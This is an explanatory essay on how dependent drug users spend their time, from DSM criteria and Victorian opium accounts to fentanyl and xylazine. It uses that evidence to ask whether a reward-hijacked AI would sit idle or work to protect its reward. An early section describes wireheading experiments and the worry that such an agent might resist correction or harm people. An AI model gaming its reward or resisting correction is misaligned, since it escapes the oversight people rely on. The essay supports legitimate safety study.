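# Passivity and Resourceful Supply-Seeking in Human Drug Addiction

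## Drug dependence, drug seeking and the question about machines

Drug dependence, or addiction, is persistent drug use that a person finds hard to stop despite the harm it does. The drug may be legal, as alcohol and nicotine are, or illegal, as heroin and cocaine are in most countries. Heroin wears off within hours, and a user who has neither the drug nor the money to buy more has to go out and get both. Popular images of the addict have long left out this effort, showing someone sedated, idle and neglectful of rent and children.

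How dependent people manage that is mostly a matter for criminologists, psychologists and clinicians, but it also bears on a problem in artificial intelligence. Engineers train many AI systems with a numerical reward, and a capable enough system might find a way to give itself the reward without doing the work. Writers on AI often compare such a system to a drug addict, and what they expect it to do depends on whether they picture a passive addict or a resourceful one.

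### The vocabulary of dependence

Doctors have used the word "dependence" in two senses. According to Scientific American's *Is There Really a Difference Between Drug Addiction and Drug Dependence?*, it once meant only the body's adaptation to a drug, but the committee behind the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, widened it to include uncontrolled use and its psychological and social consequences. In this wider sense, dependence is the whole disorder, and the bodily adaptation alone is called physical dependence.

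Regular use of almost any drug can cause physical dependence, according to the *Media Guide* from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). Coffee drinkers and patients who take a drug exactly as prescribed develop it. Someone who comes off painkillers after an operation, feels wretched for a week and never looks for more was physically dependent without being addicted. Addiction, in NIDA's definition, also involves compulsive drug seeking and continued use despite harmful consequences.

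Tolerance is the need for a larger dose to get the same effect. Withdrawal is the illness that follows when a dependent person's drug wears off, and its symptoms differ from drug to drug. As tolerance grows, the same relief costs more, and withdrawal limits the time a person has to find the next dose. Craving is a strong desire or urge to use the drug. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* reports that researchers have measured it by asking people whether they ever wanted a drug so badly that they could not think of anything else. The article explains the reasoning of the work group that revised the manual's criteria for its fifth edition, the DSM-5, in 2013.

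### Seeking and taking

Drug seeking is everything a person does to obtain a drug, such as raising money, finding a seller and travelling. Drug taking is consuming it. Suppose a smoker runs out of cigarettes late at night. She searches her coat pockets, counts her change, looks up which petrol station is still open, drives there and, because the card machine is broken, persuades the cashier to let her pay tomorrow. All of this is drug seeking. Drug taking starts when she lights a cigarette and lasts five minutes.

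Drug taking and drug seeking happen in different states of body and mind. A drug begins to act with the first puff or injection, so its effects, including any sedation, influence what the user does next. Seeking comes earlier, when the last dose is wearing off or has gone, so the drug's immediate action cannot fully explain it. A heroin user may be alert, anxious and busy for much of the time before injecting, then drowsy for an hour afterwards. An observer who visits only after the injection will see a passive person. Researchers disagree about what drives seeking. Some describe it as a habit triggered by familiar situations, and others as goal-directed action that people choose for the result they expect.

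### Both pictures in the diagnosis

The DSM-5 replaced the separate diagnoses of "abuse" and "dependence" with a single one, substance use disorder. Clinicians diagnose it by counting how many of eleven criteria a person has met within twelve months. Two or three criteria indicate a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one. NIDA uses the word "addiction" only for the severe form.

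| Group | What the clinician looks for |
|---|---|
| Impaired control | Taking more of the drug, or for longer, than intended; wanting to cut down, or trying and failing; spending a great deal of time obtaining the drug, using it or recovering from it; craving |
| Social impairment | Failing in major duties at work, school or home; continuing despite social or personal conflicts that the drug causes or worsens; giving up or cutting back important social, work or leisure activities |
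| Risky use | Using repeatedly where it is physically dangerous; continuing despite knowing of a physical or psychological problem that the drug has probably caused or worsened |
| Bodily adaptation | Tolerance; withdrawal, or taking the drug or a close relative of it to relieve or avoid withdrawal |

The diagnostic criteria reflect the neglect in the passive image of addiction by including failed duties and abandoned activities. They also include the work of getting drugs, but one criterion combines the time spent obtaining a drug with the time spent using it and recovering from it. A person can meet that criterion by lying on a sofa all day or by walking the city for ten hours in search of money and a dealer. Neglect is just as ambiguous. A father who misses the school run may be asleep in a chair or across town waiting for a phone call, so a record of neglected duties is poor evidence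 that somebody was inactive.

The World Health Organization's ICD-11, in effect since January 2022, keeps the name "dependence" and groups symptoms more broadly than the DSM-5. A diagnosis needs two of three features: impaired control, a growing priority for the drug over the rest of life, and bodily signs such as tolerance and withdrawal. Matone, Gandin and colleagues (2022), in *Alcohol and Substance Use Disorders Diagnostic Criteria Changes and Innovations in ICD-11*, point out that five DSM-5 items, from the time spent obtaining drugs to the activities given up, correspond to the single feature of growing priority. Craving has no counterpart in the ICD-11. Under either system, a person can be diagnosed without any bodily adaptation, since the remaining items are enough.

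The DSM-5 work group drew on 39 articles, covering more than 200,000 people, that tested whether the older criteria for abuse and dependence measured one condition or two. Almost all the criteria fell on one scale of severity, so failing at work and spending much of one's time on a drug are signs of the same disorder. The exception was trouble with the law, which had counted towards a diagnosis of abuse. The group dropped it because few adults reported it and it added little information. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* reports that no heavy users of alcohol, cannabis, cocaine or heroin in methadone clinics and psychiatric settings lost a diagnosis as a result. These findings are weak evidence about how much crime dependent people commit, because legal trouble depends on the police as well as on the user.

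Researchers can count dependent people with diagnostic surveys, but the surveys are a weak guide to how those people spend their days. To learn that, researchers had to ask users about their time hour by hour, or go out and watch them.

### Reward and the reward-hijacked agent

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an artificial agent, meaning a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, by scoring what it does. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so as to raise the total it can expect. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, training pushes up the sum

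r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

None of this implies a feeling. Yampolskiy wrote in his 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, that he knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense.

The reward number often comes from a reward function, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as an object, typically a computer program, that turns information about the state of the world into a real number. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the result then sits in computer memory until the training procedure reads it. Programs and memory are physical things, so an agent with enough access to the machine could alter them.

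A reward-hijacked agent is an artificial agent that gets its reward signal directly instead of doing the task its designers meant the signal to measure. Researchers more often call it a wireheaded agent, a term that goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their own brains.

Writers define wireheading differently. In *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021), the historian Thomas Moynihan and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg describe a kitchen robot that earns reward for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. They count this as wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025) use a narrower definition in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* By their definition, the robot is reward hacking because it exploits a badly chosen measure, but it would be wireheading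 only if it interfered with the measurement itself, for example by rewriting the fluid counter. A better measure fixes the first problem, while the second needs a design in which the agent cannot tamper with the measurement.

Africa and Ting also produced the narrower kind in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did a task and then graded their own work, and in one arrangement the grade was the reward. When Llama summarised news stories, its reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1, but the quality score of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an outside grader. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about three quarters of its arithmetic right, so a model can hijack its reward and still do some of the work.

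Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built something closer to an appetite. Agents in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three artificial needs that built up over time, and relieving a need earned reward. Metoyer gave them an extra action that reset all three needs at once. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and in 71 of the same 80 runs without it. The agents that failed to learn the task with the extra action gave up reward, because relief could never earn more than 0.75 in an episode, and on each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, some route that completed the task earned more than that. The agents with the extra action ended up choosing their actions almost at random.

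### Idle, or busy protecting the supply?

In both experiments the supply was free and nobody threatened it. The language model could give itself the maximum score every time, and the grid-world agent could reset its needs at any step. Africa and Ting give a short proof that hijacking beats working, which explicitly assumes that the hijacking action is available in every state. Suppose this action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and working on the task yields at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that hijacks at every step collects a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), and it loses at least 1 − r at each step it spends on the task instead. If access can fail, an agent may be able to raise its expected total by spending effort on keeping access open, and the proof does not cover that case.

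A reward-hijacked agent whose supply is insecure might sit idle, or it might work to protect the supply. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, allows for both. Hijacking could be benign if the AI stopped doing anything, but a problem if a powerful AI acted to prevent people from ending the hijacking. Yampolskiy likewise reports the view that such machines would lose all interest in useful work, and the fear that one might kill people to secure its reward. The idle outcome has at least one precedent. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries, could revise its own standards. On some nights it came to rate avoiding errors as highly as finding something new, and it then did nothing until morning because that met the new standard.

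A passive agent like this is useless, but its danger is limited because its engineers can switch it off, repair it and start again. Similarly, the addict who is imagined as passive mainly harms himself and the people who rely on him. An agent that resembles a dependent person short of supply could be more dangerous. Its reward depends on a running computer, on electricity, and on nobody correcting the fault, and a capable agent might act to secure all three.

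In The Next Web, Moynihan and Sandberg take human addicts to be passive but warn that an AI "super-junkie" might not be in an "unproductive state of stupor or inebriation". If human addicts are not passive either, or are passive only for the hour after a dose, then comparing an AI to them gives no reassurance.

Human evidence can inform this question but cannot settle it. The comparison has some basis because addiction research and reinforcement learning share a theory. Neuroscientists' models of dopamine helped to inspire reinforcement learning, which neuroscientists then used to model addiction. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) recounts this history, then tests whether an agent playing the video game Snake becomes addicted to a "drug" fruit. People can also pursue something compulsively without a chemical, as in gambling disorder, which the ICD-11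 places in the same section as drug dependence.

Yet heroin users fall ill when the drug wears off and need more of it over time, while software need not have either trait. An altered number in a computer's memory stays altered until something changes it. A hijacked agent might therefore have much less seeking to do than a heroin user, but if it planned far enough ahead, it might also guard against threats years away that no heroin user would consider. If dependent people are resourceful and busy whenever their supply is uncertain, that refutes the general claim that direct access to reward makes an agent idle. Whether a particular machine would behave the same way depends on how it came to choose its actions.

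## Where the image of the inert addict came from

The image of the addict as passive is much older than any research on how dependent people spend their days. It came mostly from poets, novelists and missionaries, and twentieth-century sociologists later built it into a theory of why people take drugs. The writers who described inert users were mostly observing, or imagining, people who already had their drug.

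### The lotus-eaters

In book 9 of Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus lands in the country of the Lotus-eaters and sends three men to find out who lives there. The inhabitants mean no harm and give the men some lotus to taste. In A. T. Murray's 1919 translation, whoever eats it loses any wish "to bring back word or to return" and wants only to stay and go on eating. Odysseus drags the weeping men back to the ships, ties them up under the rowing benches and hurries everyone else aboard before they can try it.

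Homer does not mention drowsiness. The men stop wanting to go home and want to stay and eat the lotus instead, and Odysseus has to drag them away and tie them up. They do not have to exert themselves to get the fruit, because their hosts give it to them for free.

Alfred Tennyson added the sleepiness in his 1832 poem *The Lotos-eaters*. A sailor who has eaten the lotos seems "deep-asleep", "yet all awake", and the crew sit on the sand and sing about why they will never row again. They reason that everything else in nature rests, so men should not have to toil. They think their sons have probably taken over at home, and if their home island is in confusion, "Let what is broken so remain." The poem combines sedation, idleness and neglect of family, but the sailors have also come from a ten-year war, and much of their song is about exhaustion.

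### De Quincey's two accounts

*Confessions of an English Opium-Eater*, a first-hand account by the English essayist Thomas De Quincey printed in the *London Magazine* in 1821, contains evidence both for and against the image of the inert addict. De Quincey listed torpor among the common errors about opium and wrote that its main effect was to excite. In his early years of use the excitement lasted more than eight hours, so a sensible person could time the dose so that the drowsiness came at night. Between 1804 and 1812 he seldom took opium more than once in three weeks. On those evenings he went to the opera or walked long distances through London's Saturday-night markets, listening to poor families discuss prices and losing his way in the alleys.

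De Quincey attributed opium stupor to foreigners. Relying on other people's reports, he wrote that Turkish opium-eaters sat on logs like equestrian statues. But he also admitted that opium was most enjoyable in solitude and silence, and that he had more than once sat at an open window from sunset to sunrise without wishing to move.

In 1813 a severe stomach complaint led De Quincey to take opium every day, and his account of this later period is very different. For about four years he could seldom bring himself to write a letter, and he left those he received unanswered for weeks or months. He drafted a short work on political economy, and a printer hired an extra compositor for it, but he could not finish the preface and cancelled the job. A woman he calls M. kept track of the bills. De Quincey called this condition "intellectual torpor". He insisted that the opium-eater still wishes to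 do his duty as earnestly as ever but cannot find the power to start.

He lived in a mountain cottage far from any druggist and kept his laudanum, which is opium dissolved in alcohol, in a quart vessel like a wine decanter. Somebody had to plan ahead to keep him supplied, but once the decanter was full he had no need to seek more. His torpor is good evidence of what heavy daily use could do to one scholar with plenty of opium in the house, but not of what he would have done without any.

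### Dens and missionaries

Later Victorian novelists moved the opium user into the den, a room where customers paid to lie down and smoke. Charles Dickens opened *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* (1870) in one, with the choirmaster John Jasper coming round on a broken bed among other stupefied smokers. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Man with the Twisted Lip" (1891), Dr Watson goes to a den to fetch a man who has lost track of the two days he has spent there. Both plots, however, depend on active characters. Jasper leads a double life and is the chief suspect in his nephew's disappearance. The old man Watson sees slumped over a pipe is Sherlock Holmes, working on a case in a disguise that succeeds because nobody expects an opium smoker to be doing anything.

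Missionaries presented the same image as fact. Frank Dikötter, a historian of China, collected examples for his lecture *'Patient Zero'* (2003). George Lay of the British and Foreign Bible Society described the typical smoker as having "lank and shrivelled limbs, tottering gait, sallow visage". In 1899 the missionary T. Windsor wrote that opium held hundreds of millions of people in slavery and that only faith in Christ could free them.

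These witnesses had their own interests. Bretelle-Establet (2005), reviewing the book *Narcotic Culture* that Dikötter wrote with Lars Laamann and Zhou Xun, explains that missionaries disagreed about opium until the 1880s, then united against it, arguing that it made smokers passive and unable to receive the gospels. Missionary doctors wanted control over the drug's medical use. From 1895 Chinese reformers used the image of the smoker as a symbol of national weakness, but even then, when the passive image was at its height, they also portrayed addicts as thieves and brawlers.

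### Working people who used opium

Most opium users in nineteenth-century Britain never visited an opium den. Until 1868 anyone could buy the drug like any other commodity, according to The Victorian Web. By one estimate, England had as many as 25,000 opium outlets in the 1850s. Cotton manufacturers in Manchester told De Quincey that druggists covered their counters with opium pills on Saturday afternoons to prepare for the evening demand from mill workers. He attributed this demand to wages too low for beer and spirits.

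Virginia Berridge is the main historian of this trade, and Elliott (2018) describes her *Opium and the People* (1981) as the only comprehensive work on the subject. Elliott adds that literary scholars have studied opium in fiction more than historians have. Berridge found that working people used the drug as a general remedy before modern medicines existed. Doctors in Manchester, Salford, Preston and Derby told investigators much the same, according to *Reading* (2022), a blogger's notes on working-class opium eating. They saw little opium taken as a luxury, although one druggist sold labourers two or three pounds of it on a market day. Many users had begun on medical advice and continued out of habit.

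Class affected how observers saw opium users. In the Fens, the marshy farmland of eastern England, people ate opium regularly and seemed able to control how much they took. *Popular culture case study 3 opium* (2012), a history blog, contrasts the mild reaction to them with the alarm over town workers, whose use of opium as a stimulant struck contemporaries as a threat to public order.

Dikötter argues that most opium smokers in Asia were light or occasional users, and that even habitual ones usually settled at between seven and fifteen pipes a day. When prices soared in Canton in the late 1930s, most smokers halved their consumption. A British consul on the island of Hainan reported that nearly everyone there used opium and that he saw no "opium-skeleton", only "a hardy peasantry, healthy and energetic". In the 1950s some 5,000 men boarded at a single opium house in Bangkok. They went out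 to work each morning, came back to smoke for a couple of hours, and fell asleep on the floor, so someone who visited at ten in the evening would have seen what looked like a typical opium den.

Official investigators reached a similar view of India. Campaigners against the opium trade had pressed Parliament for an inquiry, and a Royal Commission of seven British and two Indian members sat from 1893 to 1895. *Opium in India*, an article of May 1895, quotes the commission's conclusion that consumption was "as a rule a moderate use". People took opium for fever, rheumatism and diarrhoea, and many ate a little every day without increasing the dose. Excess was rare, and public opinion condemned it.

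### How far the revision goes

There are good reasons to distrust the Commission. Opium was one of the colonial government's largest sources of revenue. One commissioner, Henry Wilson, published a dissent, and the MPs Joseph Pease and John Ellis accused officials of filtering the evidence and holding back witnesses. Some later historians agree that officials interfered. Before the inquiry reported, Pringle argued in *The Opium Question*, a letter of June 1893, that eating opium in any quantity damaged digestion. He drew on his service as an army surgeon in Bengal.

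Historians of China now mostly accept that earlier writers exaggerated the country's drug problem, according to a 2005 review of *Narcotic Culture* in *The China Quarterly*. The reviewer says Dikötter, Laamann and Zhou go "well beyond" this by blaming prohibition for the real disaster. In his lecture, Dikötter went further and said no medical evidence showed that opium harmed individual users, apart from causing mild constipation. That is hard to reconcile with De Quincey's account of sweating and an "unutterable irritation of stomach" when he cut his dose. It is also hard to reconcile with the concern about opium in the Fens, where parents gave it to their children and the death rate in southern Lincolnshire matched that of some industrial towns, though nobody can tell how much of it was due to the drug.

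In *Smoke and Ashes* (2024), a history of the opium trade, the novelist Amitav Ghosh returns the emphasis to the harm the drug did. The Lowy Institute's *Book review* summarises the story as Britain fighting wars to "addict much of China to a lethal drug". According to The Spectator Australia's *Lead book review*, Ghosh suggests that perhaps 10 per cent of China's people used opium by the late nineteenth century. Dikötter could accept that figure, since he thinks use was common and dependence rare. He and Ghosh disagree about how many of those tens of millions could have stopped, which a count of users cannot settle.

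A drug can also shorten people's lives without making them idle. The mill hands, farm labourers and Bangkok boarders are evidence against the idea that regular opium use by itself stops people working. They are weaker evidence about severe dependence, because moderate users probably outnumbered severely dependent ones. And because their opium was cheap and usually legal, they don't show what dependent people do when the drug is expensive and illegal.

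### Retreatism and double failure

Sociologists gave the passive image a new basis by treating drug use as a way of giving up. In "Social Structure and Anomie" (1938), Robert Merton argued that the United States urged everyone to pursue wealth while offering many people no lawful way to get it. He sorted people's responses by whether they accepted the goal and whether they kept to the approved means.

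| Response | Goal of success | Approved means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts |
| Innovation, such as theft or fraud | Accepts | Rejects |
| Ritualism, such as going through the motions of a job | Gives up | Accepts |
| Retreatism | Gives up | Gives up |
| Rebellion | Replaces with a new goal | Replaces with new means |

Merton placed drug addicts under retreatism, along with vagrants, chronic drunkards and people with psychoses. In his explanation, a retreatist has absorbed both the goal of success and the rules for pursuing it. He cannot succeed honestly and cannot bring himself to cheat, so he ends the conflict by abandoning both the goal and the rules. The essay was theoretical, and Merton reported no study of addicts.

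Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin revised the argument in *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960), a book about gangs. They pointed out that crime has its own barriers to entry. A young thief needs people to teach him, a dealer who will buy stolen goods, and some protection from the police, and many poor neighbourhoods offer none of these. A boy who had failed at school and work might therefore fail at theft or gang fighting too. They called this "double failure" and thought such boys were especially likely to turn to drugs, though they allowed that some would lower their ambitions and live within the law.

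If double failure explains addiction, the failure should come before the drug, and addicts should be unsuccessful criminals afterwards. Edward Preble and John Casey replied in 1969 that New York's heroin users were far too busy to be in retreat. The theory also has a conceptual weakness, because giving up on a career is different from giving up on effort. A man with no ambition beyond tonight's heroin may still spend all day raising the money for it. If he steals the money, his conduct looks much like Merton's "innovation".

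For "Cats, Kicks and Color" (1957), Harold Finestone interviewed about fifty young Black heroin users in Chicago. Their ideal was the "cat", who dressed and talked well, despised regular jobs and lived for the "kick", an experience outside ordinary life. They considered heroin the best kick. Every cat paid for it with a "hustle", such as borrowing, begging, stealing, pimping or a confidence trick, and took pride in using persuasion instead of force. Finestone saw this style as a response to a society that shut young Black men out of good work.

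Cloward and Ohlin drew on this portrait in their account of drug-using groups, although the hustle fits poorly with their idea of double failure. Finestone's users rejected employment and the respectable idea of success, as Merton's theory would predict, but they worked at getting money and took care to make it look effortless. The evidence for this is a small set of interviews in which young men described themselves, probably playing up their style. Waterston (1997) later interviewed addicts in New York and presents them as part of the city's working poor, with both legal and illegal jobs. She also rejects the popular figure of the menacing "dope fiend."

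### "Zombies"

The newest version of the image of the passive addict comes from street drugs that contain animal tranquillisers. In the United States, dealers have sold fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, mixed first with the sedative xylazine and more recently with a stronger one, medetomidine. Journalists named xylazine the "zombie drug", and photographs and videos of users bent double on the pavement spread with the name. The headline of *Medetomidina* (Valverde, 2024), a Brazilian news report, presented medetomidine as a new mixture of the "zombie drug".

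Medetomidine has since spread widely. Medical Daily's *Deadly New Sedative Found in Street Drugs Across 18 States* (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a warning in April. *As medetomidine spreads globally, new advice on treating patients* (Green, 2026) reports that by November, US Drug Enforcement Administration data showed the drug in 47 states and it had reached at least six countries.

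Montaño (2026), in *Animal tranquilizer added to street opioids is complicating overdose reversals and detox*, reports from New Mexico that many users do not know they are taking the sedative. The slumped posture that makes them look like zombies therefore comes from both the opioids and the sedative that dealers add.

The same sedative makes withdrawal more dangerous. Green's September 2026 report, *Improvising in an emergency*, describes Brandie, a fentanyl user in Pittsburgh whose "brain zaps" bring her to her knees. The zaps are a sign that withdrawal has begun and that she must take more of the drug or get to a hospital, or else risk a stroke or heart attack. She wants to quit. WHYY's *Overdose deaths are falling, but Philly's changing drug supply makes quitting harder* describes people in Philadelphia struggling to find treatment that works against this kind of withdrawal. Both reports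 are about medicine, and neither follows anyone through a day of finding money and a seller.

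## What opioids and stimulants do to activity and care

The image of the passive addict fits part of a heroin user's day quite well. Opioids sedate people, and someone who has just injected heroin may not notice a thief going through his pockets. How much of the day a person spends sedated depends on the drug, the dose and the person's tolerance.

### One dose of heroin

*Heroin and its metabolites* (Milella, D'Ottavio and colleagues, 2023) reviews measurements showing that after heroin is injected into a vein, its level in arterial blood peaks in about thirty seconds, then falls by half every three or four minutes. Enzymes turn heroin into a compound called 6-MAM and then into morphine, which takes three to four hours to fall by half. The liver converts some of the morphine into another active substance, morphine-6-glucuronide, which peaks after about an hour and lasts longer than morphine.

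Users feel a dose of heroin in stages. First comes the rush, an intense pleasure that lasts about a minute. A period of stunned calm follows, in which users often "nod": the head drops, the eyes close, and the person half wakes and drifts off again. After that comes a feeling of well-being that lasts several hours. Milella and colleagues propose that heroin itself contributes to the first stage and its breakdown products to the later ones in turn. They concede that researchers have little data on how the effects change over time, so the sequence rests mainly on what users and specialists report. It also describes mood, which does not show whether a person is fit to drive to work.

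The rush from heroin depends on how users take it. Smoking it gives a rush comparable to injecting it, while snorting it gives a weaker high. Some users inject it into a muscle because they want a long, warm calm without the rush. Swallowed heroin reaches the blood only as morphine.

Withdrawal can begin within hours of a dose. A 35-year-old man in Melbourne told the interviewers for *Motivations for crystal methamphetamine-opioid co-injection/co-use* that he needed to inject every four hours. In *As safe as possible*, a study of opioid users in New York, a woman said her withdrawal started six to ten hours after a dose. *Mitragynine Attenuates Morphine Withdrawal Effects in Rats* gives a slower clinical timetable for heroin and similar drugs in humans, in which symptoms begin within 12 hours, peak at 36 to 72 hours and fade over the following four to seven days. The two accounts are compatible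 because users notice the first signs early and try to take another dose long before the peak.

Martinez, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Treating Opioid Use Disorder and Opioid Withdrawal in the Context of Fentanyl*, list the symptoms of withdrawal as anxiety, restlessness, insomnia, vomiting, diarrhoea, muscle pain, sweating and a racing heart. Someone in withdrawal may stay in bed, but he is not sedated. Many of the New York users woke up ill even when they had taken opioids the evening before, and urgently needed to get more.

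### Tolerance

With regular use, tolerance develops because the brain makes less of its own opioids and its opioid receptors become less sensitive. In *Motivation and context of concurrent stimulant and opioid use*, Fredericksen, Baker and colleagues (2024) quote a man from New England who no longer got high on ten bags of heroin.

In the 1960s, Vincent Dole, Marie Nyswander and Mary Jeanne Kreek showed that people taking methadone, a long-acting opioid, feel much less euphoria from heroin. According to *Women in Neuroscience*, they gave people addicted to heroin a daily dose of methadone for several weeks, then injected them with heroin, other narcotics or salt water, with neither patients nor staff knowing which. The experiment measured euphoria and not drowsiness, so it is only indirect evidence about sedation. *The Case against Forced Methadone Detox in the US Prisons* provides more direct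 evidence, reporting that patients on a steady dose of methadone are not sedated and can work and drive.

Tolerance therefore changes how users spend the day. In an invented example, a newcomer might inject once and be drowsy for three hours, while an experienced user might inject four times and nod for half an hour each time. The experienced user is drowsy for two hours instead of three, but has to find four doses instead of one. A larger dose or an unexpectedly strong batch brings the sedation back, but users often lack the money for larger doses. Aiden, a fentanyl user in San Francisco interviewed for *Stability or versatility* (Ondocsin, Mars and colleagues, 2025), said that he and his wife took the drug mainly to manage pain and withdrawal. They seldom used enough to feel euphoric, partly because they could not afford it.

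### Methadone and fentanyl compared

| Opioid | Onset | Duration of the main effect | How often dependent people take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin, injected | Within about a minute | Several hours | Every 4 to 10 hours, by users' own accounts |
| Fentanyl | 30 to 90 seconds when injected | 2 to 4 hours | Several times a day; some smokers at least hourly |
| Methadone, swallowed | Gradual, with no rush | About a day | Once a day |

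Methadone gives no euphoric rush. It stays in the body much longer than heroin, so a single daily dose prevents withdrawal, as *Toward an Individual Approach to Methadone Therapy of Heroin Addicts* (2006) explains. But it does not leave everyone alert. A patient on a fairly high dose in *A qualitative study of interest in and preferences for potential medications* complained of being tired a lot and used methamphetamine to keep going.

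Fentanyl shortens the cycle. Martinez and colleagues describe an animal experiment in which the level in the brain peaked and then fell by 90 per cent within five minutes of an injection, as the drug moved into muscle and fat. The body releases those stores slowly. Patients entering residential treatment still had fentanyl in their urine a week later on average, and some clinicians now regard it as a long-acting opioid with short-lived felt effects.

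That may explain why some people in *Innovation and adaptation* (Ciccarone, Holm and colleagues, 2024) smoked fentanyl more often than they needed to prevent withdrawal. The paper reports 34 interviews with fentanyl and methamphetamine users in San Francisco in 2022. A man named Karl smoked fentanyl every hour, which he called "more of a mental thing", but said that physical withdrawal would not begin until the end of the day. Others smoked because they were bored or in company. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence of how ill a person would become without the drug.

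### Added sedatives

The sedatives that dealers mix with fentanyl have lengthened the passive part of the day for many users. Philadelphia's health department found the sedative xylazine in 99 per cent of the fentanyl samples it tested in the first half of 2023. In early 2024, Reed, Martin González and colleagues interviewed 40 people who used opioids in the city's Kensington neighbourhood (*Anything can happen*, 2025). Thirty-four described regularly falling into deep sedation and waking to find their belongings gone. Twenty-two had also been sedated while moving about. They "woke" in another neighbourhood or in the middle of traffic, and one man fell onto train tracks and broke his ribs. One woman, Kendall, said fentanyl used to keep her from getting sick for about six hours, but now she was sick again every two.

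Bystanders photograph these people as "zombies", and their state is largely involuntary. Seventeen of the 40 participants disliked xylazine altogether, though ten enjoyed it without reservation, including a man who valued the way it "washes away time". Some participants had switched, or tried to switch, from injecting to smoking or snorting, partly to stay conscious.

Researchers do not yet know what causes the bent-over posture. Albert, Aboud and colleagues (2026) point out in *The opioid flexion phenotype* that nobody has measured the muscles of a person in that position. The drug may weaken the muscles that hold the back upright, or the person may simply be very sleepy. The trunk could also be rigid, since fentanyl can stiffen muscles. Staff at a supervised injection site in Vancouver recorded rigidity in 240 of 1,581 overdose responses. The evidence on sedatives such as xylazine is mixed.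 Albert and colleagues cite one study that followed patients and found that sedation lasted no longer in those who tested positive for these drugs.

Medetomidine, the stronger and longer-acting sedative that has since spread through the supply, can make people look passive during withdrawal. The share of Philadelphia's fentanyl samples containing it rose from 29 to 87 per cent between May and November 2024, according to *Responding to medetomidine in Philadelphia* (Warrick-Stone, Simpson and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a case from a clinicians' meeting, in which a man walked into a residential treatment centre, calm but with raised blood pressure. Within about five hours he was restless and vomiting, and then he lay awake but unable to answer questions. Staff sent him to hospital. The clinicians warned that patients who go quiet are the ones who most need help. A passer-by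 could easily think such a patient had just had a dose.

### Stimulants

Cocaine and methamphetamine do nearly the opposite of what heroin does. They make people alert, talkative and energetic, and they suppress sleep and appetite. Methamphetamine's effects last much longer than cocaine's, and users of either drug may take repeated doses in a binge. Ondocsin, Holm and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people for *The motives and methods of methamphetamine and ‘heroin’ co-use in West Virginia*, and one of them, Lisa, had once stayed awake for six days.

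After a stimulant binge, users may sleep for a day or more, and when a regular user stops, low mood and fatigue can last for weeks. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* reports that amphetamine withdrawal begins two to four days after the last dose and lasts two to four weeks or longer. Heroin users are therefore most passive just after taking the drug, while methamphetamine users are most passive just after running out, so an observer needs to know the drug to tell which stage a sleeping user is in.

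### Alcohol and benzodiazepines

Alcohol and benzodiazepines, two common kinds of sedative, fit the passive image better than heroin does. Alcohol in large amounts makes people clumsy, then sleepy, then unconscious. Benzodiazepines, tranquillisers such as diazepam (Valium), have similar effects. Suddenly stopping either after heavy use can cause seizures. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* gives the length of benzodiazepine withdrawal as two to eight weeks, depending on how long the drug stays in the body.

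Dependence on these drugs can be as severe as dependence on heroin, but the drugs are often easy to get. A drinker with a wage or a pension can buy a day's supply at the corner shop, and a patient may collect a month's tablets on one prescription. Such a person can be drowsy and neglectful for years without doing much to get the drug, much as De Quincey was in his cottage with a full decanter. A drinker who has run out of money has to beg, borrow or steal. Comparing a comfortable drinker with a street heroin user therefore confuses the effects of the drug with the effects of how easy it is to get.

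### Taking methamphetamine to get through the day

Many opioid users treat sedation as a nuisance and take a second drug to get rid of it. Fredericksen and colleagues collected interviews with 349 drug users in rural parts of ten American states in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 137 mentioned currently using both opioids and stimulants, and 78 per cent of them named methamphetamine. The interviewers had not set out to study stimulants and mostly asked about injected drugs, so the true share may have been higher.

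Some people took methamphetamine for a better or cheaper high. A man in Illinois paid $160 to $200 for a gram of heroin and about $50 for a gram of methamphetamine. Others took it so they could work. A janitor in Oregon used methamphetamine to get himself to his job and heroin when he came home. A mill worker, also in Oregon, did the same at least five days a week and called methamphetamine a tool. Another man worked 16 to 20 hours a day for three weeks to pay the power bill before the snow came, so that his mother and wife would have heat. He said methamphetamine was about the only thing that made this possible.

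One example from the West Virginia interviews is closer to drug seeking. Riley did not much like stimulants, but she took methamphetamine to stay awake for two days at a time and sell it, which paid for her heroin. Most people in that study put heroin first and fitted their methamphetamine use around it.

Fredericksen and colleagues thought that the wish to be productive was more prominent in rural areas, where more jobs are physical. Newer evidence from New York suggests that some people in cities have a similar motive. Aronson, Quiles and colleagues surveyed 102 people in parks and other public places during 2025 for *Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs* (2026). Of the 43 who had misused these prescription stimulants in the past month, 81 per cent had also used opioids, compared with 54 per cent of the others. In 16 further interviews, people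 described taking Adderall to wake up after fentanyl, finish a task or keep an appointment.

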